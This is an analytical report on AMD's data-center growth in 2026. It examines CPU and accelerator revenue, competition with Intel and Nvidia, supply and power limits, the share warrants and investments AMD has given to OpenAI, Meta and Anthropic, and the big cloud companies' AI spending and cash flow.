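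## Where AMD's growth comes from and what could limit it

Data centers accounted for all of AMD's growth in the year to September. Competitors' results determine whether this is evidence about the whole industry, and the answer differs between server CPUs and accelerators.

In server CPUs, Intel's sales rose almost as fast as AMD's, so most of AMD's growth there seems to have come from a growing market. Accelerators matter more for the fourth-quarter forecast, but they are harder to judge because AMD has a small share of that market and has only just launched Helios.

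### The split between CPUs and accelerators

AMD's data-center segment combines accelerators and server CPUs. Morgan Stanley estimated accelerator revenue at about $3.5 billion in the third quarter, which leaves roughly $5 billion for server CPUs and smaller products such as networking chips. Kovar reports that server sales had more than doubled from a year earlier, so server CPUs can have brought in at most about $2.5 billion in that earlier quarter.

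| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Fourth quarter 2026, implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server CPUs and smaller products | at most $2.5 billion | about $5 billion | at most $6.1–6.4 billion |
| Accelerators | at least $1.8 billion | about $3.5 billion | at least $6.1–6.4 billion |
| Data-center segment | $4.3 billion | $8.55 billion | $12.2–12.8 billion |

Server CPUs therefore added at least $2.5 billion over the year, or about 60% of the segment's growth. Even if Morgan Stanley's estimate is off, CPUs would still account for more than half of the growth unless accelerators brought in over $4.3 billion.

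CPUs and accelerators both had record revenue, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026). But CPU growth rose from more than 70% in the second quarter to more than 100% in the third, while accelerator growth probably slowed. Millward reports that accelerator sales more than doubled in the second quarter, compared with a period of tight export controls, and the estimates above imply that they grew by at most 92% in the third.

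The last column assumes that AMD meets its $17 billion forecast and that accelerators overtake server CPUs. 东方财富网 lists the second assumption under fourth-quarter guidance in the summary above its translation of the call. Su's opening remarks were less specific but also suggested this, as she expected data-center growth to speed up and Helios deployments to rise substantially. The lower total assumes that sales in the rest of AMD stay flat, and the higher one assumes that PC-chip revenue falls by 23%.

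To overtake CPUs, accelerators would need their revenue to rise by at least 74% in three months, and they would then supply at least two-thirds of the segment's growth in the quarter. The forecast is therefore mainly about accelerators, whereas the good news in the third-quarter results was mainly about CPUs.

### Why AI agents need ordinary processors

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in an application:

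1. A CPU gathers the request and the relevant files and turns them into tokens.
2. An accelerator runs the model on those tokens. The output is text, which may contain a command, such as an instruction to run the application's tests.
3. Software on a CPU reads the command and starts a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer meant to keep the agent's mistakes away from other users' data.
4. A CPU runs the tests inside the sandbox.
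5. The CPU turns the test results into tokens and passes them to the accelerator, which produces the next command.

The agent repeats the last four steps until the tests pass or it gives up, which can take dozens of rounds.

Accelerators are badly suited to the fourth step. They are fast because they perform the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. A test program runs a long series of small, different operations, many of which depend on the result of the previous one. It also often has to wait for a file or a database. In addition, almost all such software was written for CPUs.

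Agents use far more CPU time than chatbots, partly because of these repeated rounds. The sandbox also usually keeps its share of the server's memory while the model generates the next command. An agent that works for an hour may need a sandbox for the whole hour, whereas a simple chatbot question takes very little CPU time.

Wheatley writes that agents run much more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs. This is true of the tools an agent uses, but large models still run mostly on accelerators. More agents therefore mean more demand for both CPUs and accelerators.

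AMD has designed a cabinet of servers for this work, called Helion (not to be confused with Helios). Customers can order it with CPUs alone or with a mix of CPUs and accelerators. The all-CPU version holds up to 144 Venice processors, which together can run nearly 74,000 threads, or streams of instructions, at once. If a sandbox needed four threads, one cabinet could hold about 18,000 sandboxes. Kovar reports that the first systems are due to ship in the fourth quarter, too late to have affected the third.

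CPUs also serve as "head nodes" in AI machines, where they feed data to the accelerators and coordinate them. OpenAI chose AMD's Turin CPUs for this job in its first systems with custom accelerators. AMD can therefore sell CPUs to a customer that uses someone else's accelerators, which ties its CPU business to AI spending in general.

Agents can't explain all of the growth in CPU sales, however. Su said in August that they were the fastest-growing part of the server CPU market but still the smallest, Millward reports. Su divided the market into three parts (general-purpose servers, agents and head nodes), so agents made up less than a third of it. If the same was true of AMD's sales in the third quarter, agents brought in less than $1.7 billion. That would be at most two-thirds of the $2.5 billion increase, even if AMD had sold nothing for agents a year earlier.

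The rest came from head nodes and ordinary computing. Hyperscalers bought EPYC servers to run more internal services and expand their public clouds, and dozens of companies in finance, retail, health care and communications bought their first EPYC servers. Investors who count the whole increase as AI spending overstate AI's share, although AI may also be driving some of the growth in ordinary computing.

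### The comparison with Intel

AMD's fourth-quarter forecast of $17 billion is higher than Intel's. Analysts had expected about the same amount from Intel, but its forecast fell short mainly because of PCs and the explosion at its Israeli plant, with servers contributing little to the gap.

Data-center revenue is a better comparison. AMD's rose from $4.3 billion to $8.55 billion. Intel's rose by nearly 80% to $7.3 billion, so it must have been about $4.1 billion a year earlier. AMD's share of the two companies' combined total went from about 52% to 54%. If its share had stayed the same, AMD's revenue would have been about $8.2 billion, so the gain in share explains less than a tenth of its growth.

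That calculation includes AMD's accelerators, which Intel's customers might never have considered buying from Intel. Comparing only AMD's server CPU sales, about $5 billion, with Intel's data-center revenue makes the gain in share a larger part of AMD's growth. The gain explains about an eighth of the growth in AMD's CPU sales if they exactly doubled, or about a fifth if they rose by 120%. Either way, most of the growth came from customers spending more on both companies' chips.

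Morgan Stanley's shipment figures, up about 50% for AMD and only 4% for Intel, favor AMD much more. A shortage would explain both sets of figures. In an August analysis, *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, the trade journalist Morgan (2026) argues that sudden demand for agents' sandboxes let every CPU maker sell out at prices of its choosing. Intel could charge more but apparently couldn't make many more chips, and investors worried about its ability to meet demand when its shares collapsed in October. Some of AMD's new customers may have bought its processors because those were the ones they could get.

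Spending is a better measure of demand across the industry than the number of chips sold, and by these estimates customers spent almost 90% more on the two companies' server products. But AMD's server-CPU growth, like Intel's, came partly from higher revenue per chip, and high prices may not last. If Intel and AMD both make more chips in 2027, some of the price increase could disappear even if interest in AI doesn't fall.

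AMD's plans for 2027 probably assume that it will take more market share from competitors. If the server-CPU market grew by 50% in 2027, roughly the yearly rate that AMD forecasts until 2030, and the company's server sales doubled as planned, its share of the market's revenue would rise from 46% to about 61%. If its share stayed the same, the whole market would have to double for AMD to meet its plan. The market may well grow faster than 50% in 2027, since the forecast rate is a five-year average, but AMD would still have to do unusually well.

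Several cloud companies design their own Arm-based chips and use them instead of buying from AMD or Intel. Morgan describes the CPU market as split roughly into thirds between Intel, AMD and Arm chips. AMD's claim of 46% may be consistent with this, because a cloud company that uses its own processors doesn't record a sale. Comparing only Intel and AMD leaves out these chips and may understate growth in demand for server CPUs.

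### Helios and the fourth quarter

AMD started volume shipments of the MI455X in the third quarter, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle brought their first Helios racks online, Kovar reports. AMD kept to its schedule, having said in an earlier strategy statement that Helios would be available from the third quarter of 2026. HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others are due to begin shipping the systems in the fourth quarter.

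Su said that customers were running their latest models on Helios and that production was still at an early stage. Reuters described Meta as testing early systems, which sounds more tentative, but both accounts can be true in the first weeks of a new machine. Blackwood argues that large customers will judge Helios by how much capacity AMD delivers, how well its networking performs, how easily they can move their software to it and what the whole system costs.

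Software has long been an obstacle for Nvidia's competitors, because developers wrote much of their AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. AI may be reducing that obstacle. Su said an engineer at Anthropic used Claude to get Anthropic's latest model running on a rack of AMD's older MI355X accelerators in a weekend, according to 东方财富网's translation. The work might once have taken a team weeks, though this is a single account from AMD, which sells to Anthropic and has agreed to invest in it.

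The launch makes the fourth-quarter forecast harder to interpret. Some customers probably waited for Helios instead of buying older accelerators, and their purchases now fall in the same few months. AMD also sells more with each accelerator than it used to. Morgan notes that revenue from AI accelerators now includes the rack components AMD sells to makers of Helios systems. A 74% jump in accelerator revenue would therefore not mean that customers were installing 74% more computing power.

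Sales of Helios also help explain why AMD expects a slightly lower gross margin. StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary and transcript of AMD's August earnings call, reports that managers told analysts new accelerators start with a margin slightly below the company's average, while server CPUs raise the average. The managers expected the accelerators' margin to improve as production grew.

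If AMD reaches the fourth-quarter level implied by its forecast, its accelerator target for 2027 looks less ambitious. Su told analysts in August that an estimate of about $30 billion for 2027 might be too low (Wang, 2026, *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue may be too low*). That estimate averages $7.5 billion a quarter, only about a fifth more than the level implied for the end of 2026. Morgan Stanley's $40 billion forecast requires an average of $10 billion a quarter.

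### The comparison with Nvidia

AMD is still a small supplier of accelerators. It expects the accelerator market to grow from about $200 billion in 2025 to about $1.4 trillion in 2030. If the market grew at a constant annual rate, it would be worth about $300 billion in 2026 and $440 billion in 2027. AMD's third-quarter accelerator sales, annualized, come to $14 billion, or about 5% of the 2026 figure. Most of the rest goes to Nvidia.

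Morgan judged in August that AMD was growing roughly in line with the market rather than taking share from Nvidia. If so, its past accelerator sales are a reasonable indicator of demand across the industry.

The forecast sales of $40 billion in 2027 would give AMD about 9% of that year's estimated market, nearly twice its present share. Those sales would be $26 billion above its current annual pace, an increase equal to almost 9% of the whole market in 2026.

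A few large customers could provide this increase. Meta or Anthropic might buy more from AMD without spending more on accelerators overall, either to avoid depending on Nvidia or because AMD's warrants and investments make the deal more attractive. Strong AMD accelerator sales in 2027 would therefore be weaker evidence about AI spending across the industry than AMD's CPU sales in 2026, unless Nvidia's sales rose too.

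AMD also competes with accelerators that its customers design. Customers compare the two on cost, flexibility and how quickly they can be deployed, according to 东方财富网's summary. OpenAI is using both. If OpenAI came to prefer its own accelerators, AMD would lose sales of Helios but could keep selling the CPUs that work alongside them.

Morgan expects AMD to eventually do as well against Nvidia as it did against Intel, but only after a price war, which could reduce AMD's margins even as it sold more chips.

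### Chips and memory

Roughly three gigawatts of AMD systems are planned for 2027. If customers installed all of them and the resulting revenue matched Morgan Stanley's figure of $40 billion, each gigawatt would bring AMD about $13 billion. Delaying half a gigawatt until 2028 would then reduce AMD's 2027 revenue by almost $7 billion. Even if no customer canceled an order, AMD would grow about 67% that year instead of the 80% it has forecast.

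Delays can start at several points in production. TSMC makes the processor chips on silicon wafers, and memory companies stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant then mounts the processors and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. The plant attaches the interposer to a substrate, which connects the package to a circuit board. The scarcest part limits output. If memory runs short, for example, extra processor chips don't let AMD make more working accelerators.

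In August, Su said AMD had secured enough wafers, substrates, interposers and high-bandwidth memory for its commitments, with a little to spare, Morgan reports. In November, the company acknowledged that demand exceeded supply, according to 东方财富网. Both statements can be true, because AMD can have enough parts to meet its forecast but too few to fill every order its customers want to place. But Wheatley goes too far in reporting that AMD had none of Intel's trouble meeting demand.

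AMD had also obtained more supply since August. Su visited Taiwan in October to meet TSMC and other suppliers, and said afterwards that AMD would increase its supply substantially. AMD's $11.5 billion of inventory partly supports this, since the company has clearly been buying ahead. But the total doesn't show which parts AMD holds, and a company waiting for memory can build up a large stock of unfinished accelerators.

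The PC slump is independent evidence that memory is scarce, and it suggests that AI companies are getting the memory they want by paying more than PC makers can. The shortage might therefore raise AMD's costs before it limits the number of systems AMD can ship. 东方财富网 lists the rising price of high-bandwidth memory as a threat to AMD's profits.

Shortages also make it harder to judge demand from AMD's sales. When a company can't fill all its orders, its revenue depends on how much it can make, so some customers could drop out without reducing sales. AMD's forecast would then be safer than it looks. But buyers who fear a shortage sometimes order more than they need, or order the same capacity from two suppliers, and cancel the surplus once supplies improve. The "larger deployment plans" that Su gave as the reason for the higher targets may include some orders of this kind.

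### Power and sites

Su bases her claim of "good visibility" into land and power for 2027 on joint planning with customers. That is more specific than a general assurance, and AMD has good reason to check the sites because it pays for parts well in advance.

A planned data center may still lack a grid connection, cooling or a finished building. AMD's customers or their landlords own the buildings, and AMD can't make a power company work faster. High interest rates or local political opposition could also slow construction.

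The quick start of the first Helios racks is encouraging about the machines, but it is little evidence that customers can get power on this scale. If each rack and its cooling needed about 200 kilowatts, three gigawatts would supply around 15,000 racks. A few racks usually fit in an existing data center, but thousands may need new buildings and new power lines.

A shortage of sites may not show up in AMD's revenue immediately. AMD sells Helios components to server makers, which assemble the systems and deliver them to data centers, so it could record sales for racks that then sit in a warehouse for lack of electricity. Its revenue would be affected only when server makers or their customers postponed further orders. A better test will come in the first half of 2027, when Anthropic is due to start installing its first gigawatt.

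## AMD shares and money given to its customers

AMD has promised to invest in Meta and in Anthropic, which is due to install that first gigawatt. It has also given OpenAI and Meta the right to buy AMD shares for almost nothing if they buy enough accelerators. Skeptics therefore call part of the demand for AMD's products circular.

In the extreme case, a supplier gives a customer $1 billion and the customer spends all of it on the supplier's chips. The supplier reports $1 billion of revenue, although its own money paid for the chips. Milder kinds of vendor financing, such as carmakers' loans to car buyers, are common and often harmless. But telecom-equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s, and when many of those customers went bankrupt, the suppliers lost both the loans and the future orders.

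### What AMD has promised each customer

OpenAI signed first, on 5 October 2025. AMD granted it a warrant to buy up to 160 million shares at one cent each, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI becomes entitled to the first portion of the shares after AMD has delivered one gigawatt of MI450-series accelerators, and to all 160 million only if purchases reach six gigawatts.

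AMD's share price must also reach targets that rise to $600 for the final tranche. Even after a tranche vests, OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise the warrant and take the shares. AMD removed the detailed schedules from the public version, so outsiders don't know how many shares vest at each step.

OpenAI has committed to buy only the first of the six gigawatts. Purchases by other companies on its behalf count towards the total, so OpenAI could earn the shares even if a cloud company bought the chips. OpenAI loses any shares it has not earned when the warrant expires in October 2030, or earlier if AMD ends the supply agreement because OpenAI has broken it.

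Meta received almost the same terms in February 2026. AMD announced that Meta's warrant also covers up to 160 million shares and that the first tranche vests when AMD has shipped one gigawatt. The price is also one cent a share (Fortune, 2026). According to the filing, as reproduced by the data provider Boardroom Alpha, the warrant also has share-price thresholds that rise to $600, and it expires in February 2031.

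Reports differ on how much Meta might spend. Reuters puts the deal at up to $60 billion of chips over five years, while Fortune's headline gives up to $100 billion. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, expected "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt", according to Tom's Hardware. Reuters' figure is at the bottom of that range, since six gigawatts at $10 billion each would come to $60 billion.

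AMD plans to invest money in Anthropic instead of giving it shares. On 22 July 2026, AMD announced that Anthropic would install up to two gigawatts of Helios systems and that AMD had committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic "in the future". The announcement mentions no warrant. AMD will also use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, throughout its engineering and product development, so it will be Anthropic's customer as well as its supplier and shareholder.

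BTW Media reports that AMD will make the investment in stages as Anthropic installs the chips, a condition AMD's announcement doesn't mention. It also says the companies disclosed no firm minimum purchase, and describes the agreement as closer to a set of options than a completed sale.

AMD announced its investment in Meta last, on 27 October 2026, a week before its results. It said it would put $1 billion into Meta's share sale (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*). Nvidia had pledged $3 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*, reported that the purchases were part of expanded chip partnerships.

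| | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of agreement | October 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Planned accelerators | up to 6 gigawatts | up to 6 gigawatts | up to 2 gigawatts |
| AMD shares under warrant | up to 160 million | up to 160 million | none announced |
| Exercise price | $0.01 a share | $0.01 a share | – |
| First tranche vests | after 1 gigawatt | after 1 gigawatt | – |
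| Full vesting | at 6 gigawatts | at 6 gigawatts | – |
| Share-price target for final tranche | $600 | $600 | – |
| Warrant expires | October 2030 | February 2031 | – |
| AMD's investment in the customer | – | $1 billion | up to $5 billion |

### How a warrant works as a rebate

AMD's warrants work much like a rebate. A shop that sells a $1,000 television and later sends the buyer $200 has in effect charged $800. AMD, however, pays the rebate in its own shares, whose price keeps changing.

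AMD and OpenAI seem to see it this way too. OpenAI said the warrant was meant "to further align strategic interests", and AMD used the same words about Meta. In the warrant, the companies call it a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement and agree to treat it as a "sales discount or allowance" for US tax purposes.

At $484 a share, roughly the closing price on 3 November, 160 million shares are worth about $77 billion. Exercising the whole warrant would cost the customer $1.6 million, which it could pay in cash or by giving up about 3,300 of the shares.

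Suppose Meta pays $10 billion per gigawatt, in line with Reuters' total, and the shares vest in six equal steps. The real steps are secret, but on these assumptions the first one would go like this:

1. Meta pays AMD $10 billion for one gigawatt of accelerators.
2. AMD ships them, and Meta becomes entitled to about 26.7 million shares.
3. Once it has met the other conditions, Meta buys the shares for about $267,000.
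4. Meta sells them to other investors at $484 each and receives about $12.9 billion.

Meta would have recovered the full price of the chips and made a $2.9 billion profit, which it could put towards the next gigawatt. If the whole purchase cost $100 billion instead of $60 billion, each gigawatt would cost $16.7 billion and the shares would still cover 77% of it.

The result changes a great deal with AMD's share price:

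| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | As a share of $60 billion | As a share of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $196 (just before the Meta deal) | $31 billion | 52% | 31% |
| $300 (Morgan Stanley's pessimistic case) | $48 billion | 80% | 48% |
| $484 (3 November 2026) | $77 billion | 129% | 77% |
| $600 (target for the final tranche) | $96 billion | 160% | 96% |

The February price is an estimate based on the $320 billion market value given in *Meta could end up owning 10% of AMD in new chip deal*, a Financial Times article. The first three rows also assume that every tranche vests, which requires AMD's share price to reach $600 at some point. If it never did, the customer would receive fewer than 160 million shares.

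AMD's share price did rise above $600 in the autumn, as Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reports. Meta still had to buy the accelerators to get its shares. Whether a brief spell above $600 is enough to meet the price condition depends on details that AMD hasn't published.

A customer might also get less than the market price if it sold tens of millions of shares at once. But a customer that kept its shares could gain more than in the example if the price rose further.

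### Why the discount depends on AMD's share price

The value of a discount given in AMD shares can change by billions of dollars in a day, whereas in an ordinary sale both sides know the discount when they sign. AMD's shares fell 10.88% on 30 October and another 7.52% on 2 November, to $466.84, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). The two drops cut the value of 160 million shares by about $16 billion.

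The warrants are an unreliable way to pay for data centers because the rebate they provide would shrink when customers needed it most. AMD's shares are likely to fall when investors worry about AI spending, which is also when customers would find it hardest to borrow or sell their own shares. A lower share price could also keep later tranches from vesting, which might give a customer less reason to buy more than the gigawatts it had firmly ordered.

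The same link helps AMD when its shares rise. A higher share price makes the warrants more valuable, which gives customers more reason to buy accelerators. More orders lead investors to expect higher profits, and the shares may rise again. An investor who treats AMD's orders as independent proof of demand could therefore be relying partly on other investors' enthusiasm.

AMD's share price also depends on businesses that have little to do with these customers. Part of the share price's rise in 2026 came from the boom in server CPUs, which made the warrants more valuable even though CPU purchases don't count towards vesting. AMD may therefore end up giving a much larger discount on accelerators than it intended when it signed the deals.

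### Who bears the cost

AMD would fund the rebate by issuing new shares, which would leave existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares at the end of April 2026, according to the cover of its first-quarter report (AMD (2026)). Meta's right to "as much as 10%" of AMD is a right to 160 million shares, which is about 10% of that number. If AMD issued them all, Meta would own about 9% of the enlarged company.

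If OpenAI and Meta both received all their shares, existing shareholders would own about 84% of AMD, so each share would earn 16% less for any given profit. The 320 million new shares would be worth about $155 billion at the 3 November price. But investors have known the main terms of both warrants for months, so the share price probably already reflects much of this dilution.

The $77 billion cost looks high next to AMD's likely profit on the chips. At a gross margin of 55%, AMD would make a gross profit of $33 billion on sales of $60 billion to Meta, or $55 billion on sales of $100 billion. At the share price before the deal, the warrant was worth at most $31 billion, so the deal looked much better for AMD when it signed.

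The warrants cost shareholders this much only if the shareholders have also done very well. Between the Meta deal and 3 November, the value of AMD's existing shares rose by about $470 billion, roughly six times what Meta's warrant was worth on 3 November. According to the Financial Times article, Lisa Su said AMD was giving Meta "a chance to participate if AMD shareholders do well". But Meta benefits from the whole increase even though its orders can't explain most of it, which weakens this defense.

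Before the market opened on the day the deal was announced, AMD's shares were up more than 9% according to Fortune and 14% according to the Financial Times. Investors knew that Meta might receive 160 million new shares, so they must have expected the orders to be worth more to AMD than the dilution would cost. Hu said the deal would increase adjusted earnings per share.

The warrants carry different risks from a traditional vendor loan, in which the supplier loses money if the customer fails. If OpenAI stopped buying, AMD would lose future sales, but OpenAI would also lose the shares it had yet to earn. The warrants therefore cost AMD's shareholders more when things go well than when they go badly.

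AMD's investment in Anthropic is riskier in this respect because it uses cash, and AMD's free cash flow was only about $0.55 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic ran into trouble, AMD could lose a large customer and much of its $5 billion at the same time. But AMD gets a stake in Anthropic that could become more valuable.

### How the warrants affect AMD's accounts

US accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a price cut. The seller estimates the warrant's value on the grant date and deducts part of it from revenue each time the customer buys. For example, if AMD sold a gigawatt for $10 billion and the warrant shares linked to it were worth $3 billion on the grant date, AMD would receive $10 billion in cash and report $7 billion of revenue.

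When AMD deducts the warrants from revenue, it normally uses their value on the grant date, even if the share price later changes. If the shares tripled in price, the customer's real discount would triple, but AMD would still deduct $3 billion. Reported revenue can therefore understate what the warrants cost shareholders, even after the deduction.

The rules also require companies to record some warrants as liabilities, depending on their terms. A company has to keep updating the value of these warrants and report the changes outside revenue. AMD's $1.1 billion charge in the third quarter looks like such an update, because it was a change in the warrants' value that AMD left out of adjusted profit.

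If so, the charge is separate from any deduction from revenue. This is another reason not to use Morgan Stanley's comparison with accelerator sales to measure the discount.

Adjusted earnings per share exclude the $1.1 billion, but they still reflect the dilution once a customer takes its shares, because AMD then divides its profit by a larger number of shares.

OpenAI and Meta had almost certainly not earned any shares by the end of September. On Hu's figures, one gigawatt should bring AMD at least $10 billion. AMD sold about $3.5 billion of accelerators to all its customers in the third quarter, when it had just begun shipping the MI455X in volume.

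The first tranches may also vest later than planned. Su said in February that Meta would earn its first shares in the second half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported in July that OpenAI's first gigawatt was due in the same period. Two gigawatts would bring AMD at least $20 billion of accelerator revenue. But AMD's fourth-quarter forecast implies at most about $11 billion for the half-year, even assuming no growth in server CPU revenue. At least one of the two gigawatts will probably not be completed until 2027.

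### How circular the demand is

In February, Vivek Arya, an analyst at BofA Securities, asked Su why AMD had to give away shares to win orders if demand for its accelerators was so strong. Su replied that such deals were good for AMD's shareholders because they guaranteed a certain level of business. The guarantee is only partial, since OpenAI's binding order covers one gigawatt out of six.

AMD probably gave OpenAI and Meta warrants because customers take a risk when they switch from Nvidia, and very large ones can demand something in return. So the warrants may have won AMD business from Nvidia without making either company spend more on AI.

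Customers also had other reasons to buy. Meta (2026) said it wanted hardware from several suppliers, alongside the accelerators it designs itself, to make its infrastructure more resilient. Anthropic's Tom Brown gave a similar reason, and the company already used Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's accelerators. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all worked with earlier AMD accelerators before signing these agreements. But they had not announced anything close to the six gigawatts in each of OpenAI's and Meta's agreements, or the two in Anthropic's, so AMD's financial help may well have affected how much they planned to buy.

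The timing of the payments limits the circularity. OpenAI and Meta have to pay for a full gigawatt before they receive any AMD shares, and the warrants cost AMD no cash. The two companies must also fund buildings, power and other equipment, which the warrants don't cover. When they eventually sell their shares, the cash will come from other investors rather than AMD, although those investors are betting on AMD's future and may know little about whether its customers' data centers are profitable.

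ABI Research distinguished AMD's warrants from Nvidia's deals, in which the supplier takes a stake in the customer. The distinction was fair when Meta signed in February, but by the end of October AMD had made both kinds of deal and was supporting Meta in both ways.

AMD's $1 billion investment in Meta was less than 2% of the $60 billion that Meta might spend on AMD's chips, so it made little difference to what Meta could afford. Meta could easily have raised the money without AMD. Dina reports that Meta increased its sale of ordinary shares to $25 billion and that investors asked for about five times as many shares as were on offer.

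AMD's investment in Anthropic matters more. Two gigawatts would cost $20 billion to $33 billion at the prices implied by reports on Meta's deal, so AMD's $5 billion would cover 15% to 25% of that. If AMD invested the full amount while Anthropic was installing the first gigawatt, the money could cover up to half of that gigawatt's cost. AMD's spending on Claude would add to this, though AMD would presumably pay for some AI tools anyway.

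AMD may be getting better terms from its customers. It offered OpenAI and Meta shares for a cent each, but nine months after the OpenAI deal, it signed Anthropic by promising to invest in the company in return for a stake. This fits AMD's account of growing demand, although a smaller order would also justify a smaller incentive.

### How much revenue is affected

AMD did not say how much of its third-quarter revenue came from OpenAI and Meta. Accelerators brought in about $3.5 billion, or 26% of AMD's revenue, which is the most that could count towards the two companies' warrants. Some of that came from other customers. Dina lists Microsoft and Oracle among the companies running the first Helios racks, and neither is a party to the warrant agreements. Some of Oracle's purchases could still count towards OpenAI's warrant if Oracle bought the chips on OpenAI's behalf.

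Meta also buys AMD's server CPUs and has installed millions of them over several generations, but those purchases don't earn it any shares. The record CPU sales that did most to lift AMD's third-quarter results therefore raise little suspicion that AMD is funding its customers' purchases.

The fourth-quarter forecast is more exposed because AMD expects accelerators to bring in more revenue than server CPUs, which would require at least 36% of the total. Morgan Stanley's estimates imply that accelerators would bring in about 40% in 2027. Most of the roughly three gigawatts planned for that year could go to customers that AMD is helping, since Anthropic is due to start on its first gigawatt and OpenAI and Meta will probably still be installing theirs.

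## Whether the buyers earn enough to keep spending

AMD can subsidize part of what OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic buy, but its customers must pay for most of it themselves. Their accounts are therefore better evidence than AMD's about investors' main fear. In the third quarter of 2026, the big cloud companies' income from AI was growing fast, but their spending was growing faster.

### Spending and commitments

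Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company figures collected in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That would be about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion Tom's Hardware reported for 2025. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a total of more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

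| | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion in the third quarter |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | positive in the third quarter |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion in the third quarter |

Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's total also covers robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Very little of the four companies' spending goes to AMD. Even if they bought everything AMD's data-center segment sells at its third-quarter pace, they would spend less than 5% of their 2026 budgets on it.

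The companies have also signed contracts for later years. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments at the four companies and Oracle, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leases that have not yet started make up $1.3 trillion, and other orders, such as those for equipment and energy, make up $1.9 trillion. Alphabet's commitments are more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what they were a year earlier, and Meta's are more than $800 billion.

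The $3 trillion is hard to compare with a year's capital spending because some of the leases run for 30 years. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be about $320 billion a year, less than half of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. The total also includes Meta's consumer hardware and content licensing at Alphabet and Amazon. But Bloomberg left out existing leases and debt, and its figures for Microsoft's orders date from June, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of the count.

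These contracts make a sudden stop in spending less likely, because a company that has leased a data center pays rent whether or not it fills the building, so it has a good reason to buy chips for it. But if the company runs short of cash, chips it has not yet ordered may be the easiest cost to cut.

### Where the cash went

Amazon's cash from operations rose by 29% to $168.3 billion in the year to September, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). That increase of about $38 billion covered only about 40% of the $94.8 billion rise in its purchases of property and equipment. A year earlier, free cash flow had been positive, at $14.8 billion.

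Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter and fell further in the third. In *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*, Wheatley (2026) finds the third-quarter result puzzling because capital spending was $51.4 billion, below the $55.1 billion analysts expected. A European fine over Android may explain part of it. Alphabet's quarterly filing records a $5.2 billion payment for the fine, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. If Alphabet paid it during that quarter, more than half of the negative cash flow was unrelated to AI.

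Meta's profits fell, as did its cash flow. Meta (2026) reported that its revenue rose 26% but its costs rose 68%, halving its operating margin from 40% to 20%. Legal settlements account for some of this, according to the headline of Gerut (2026), *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

Meta's return on AI is the hardest to measure because most of it comes through advertising. The number of ads Meta showed rose 10% and their average price rose 14%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said "our investments are paying off". He may be right, but Meta would have sold more ads in 2026 even without new AI models, and an outsider can't tell how much of the increase came from AI.

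### Borrowing and share sales

Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year, Wheatley reports. Alphabet also raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). The added debt and the share sales total about $188 billion, close to a year of Alphabet's capital spending.

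Alphabet can afford the interest on its extra debt, which would be about $5 billion a year at an assumed rate of 5%. Its operating income is about $40 billion a quarter. Its guarantees for other companies are more worrying. It has promised up to $98.5 billion to back data centers and power equipment that other companies use, and would have to pay some of those bills if the tenants could not. The tenants are most likely to fail to pay when demand for AI is weak, which is also when Alphabet's own data centers would earn less.

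Other companies are in a weaker position. Oracle was the first large technology company whose free cash flow turned negative because of AI data centers, and it doesn't expect it to turn positive again until 2028. IT之家 reports that Oracle plans to reduce its early costs through customer prepayments and vendor financing. Its suppliers would then carry part of the risk, as AMD does with its warrants.

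Luke Lango, an independent technology analyst, wrote after Alphabet's results that the company had a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a "nobody wants it" problem. This seems right for Alphabet, but either problem could reduce AMD's orders.

### What the cloud companies earn

Revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, grew 39.3% in the third quarter to $46 billion, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion. Both are very profitable. AWS had operating income of $17.8 billion, about 39% of its revenue, and Google Cloud's margin was 36.2%.

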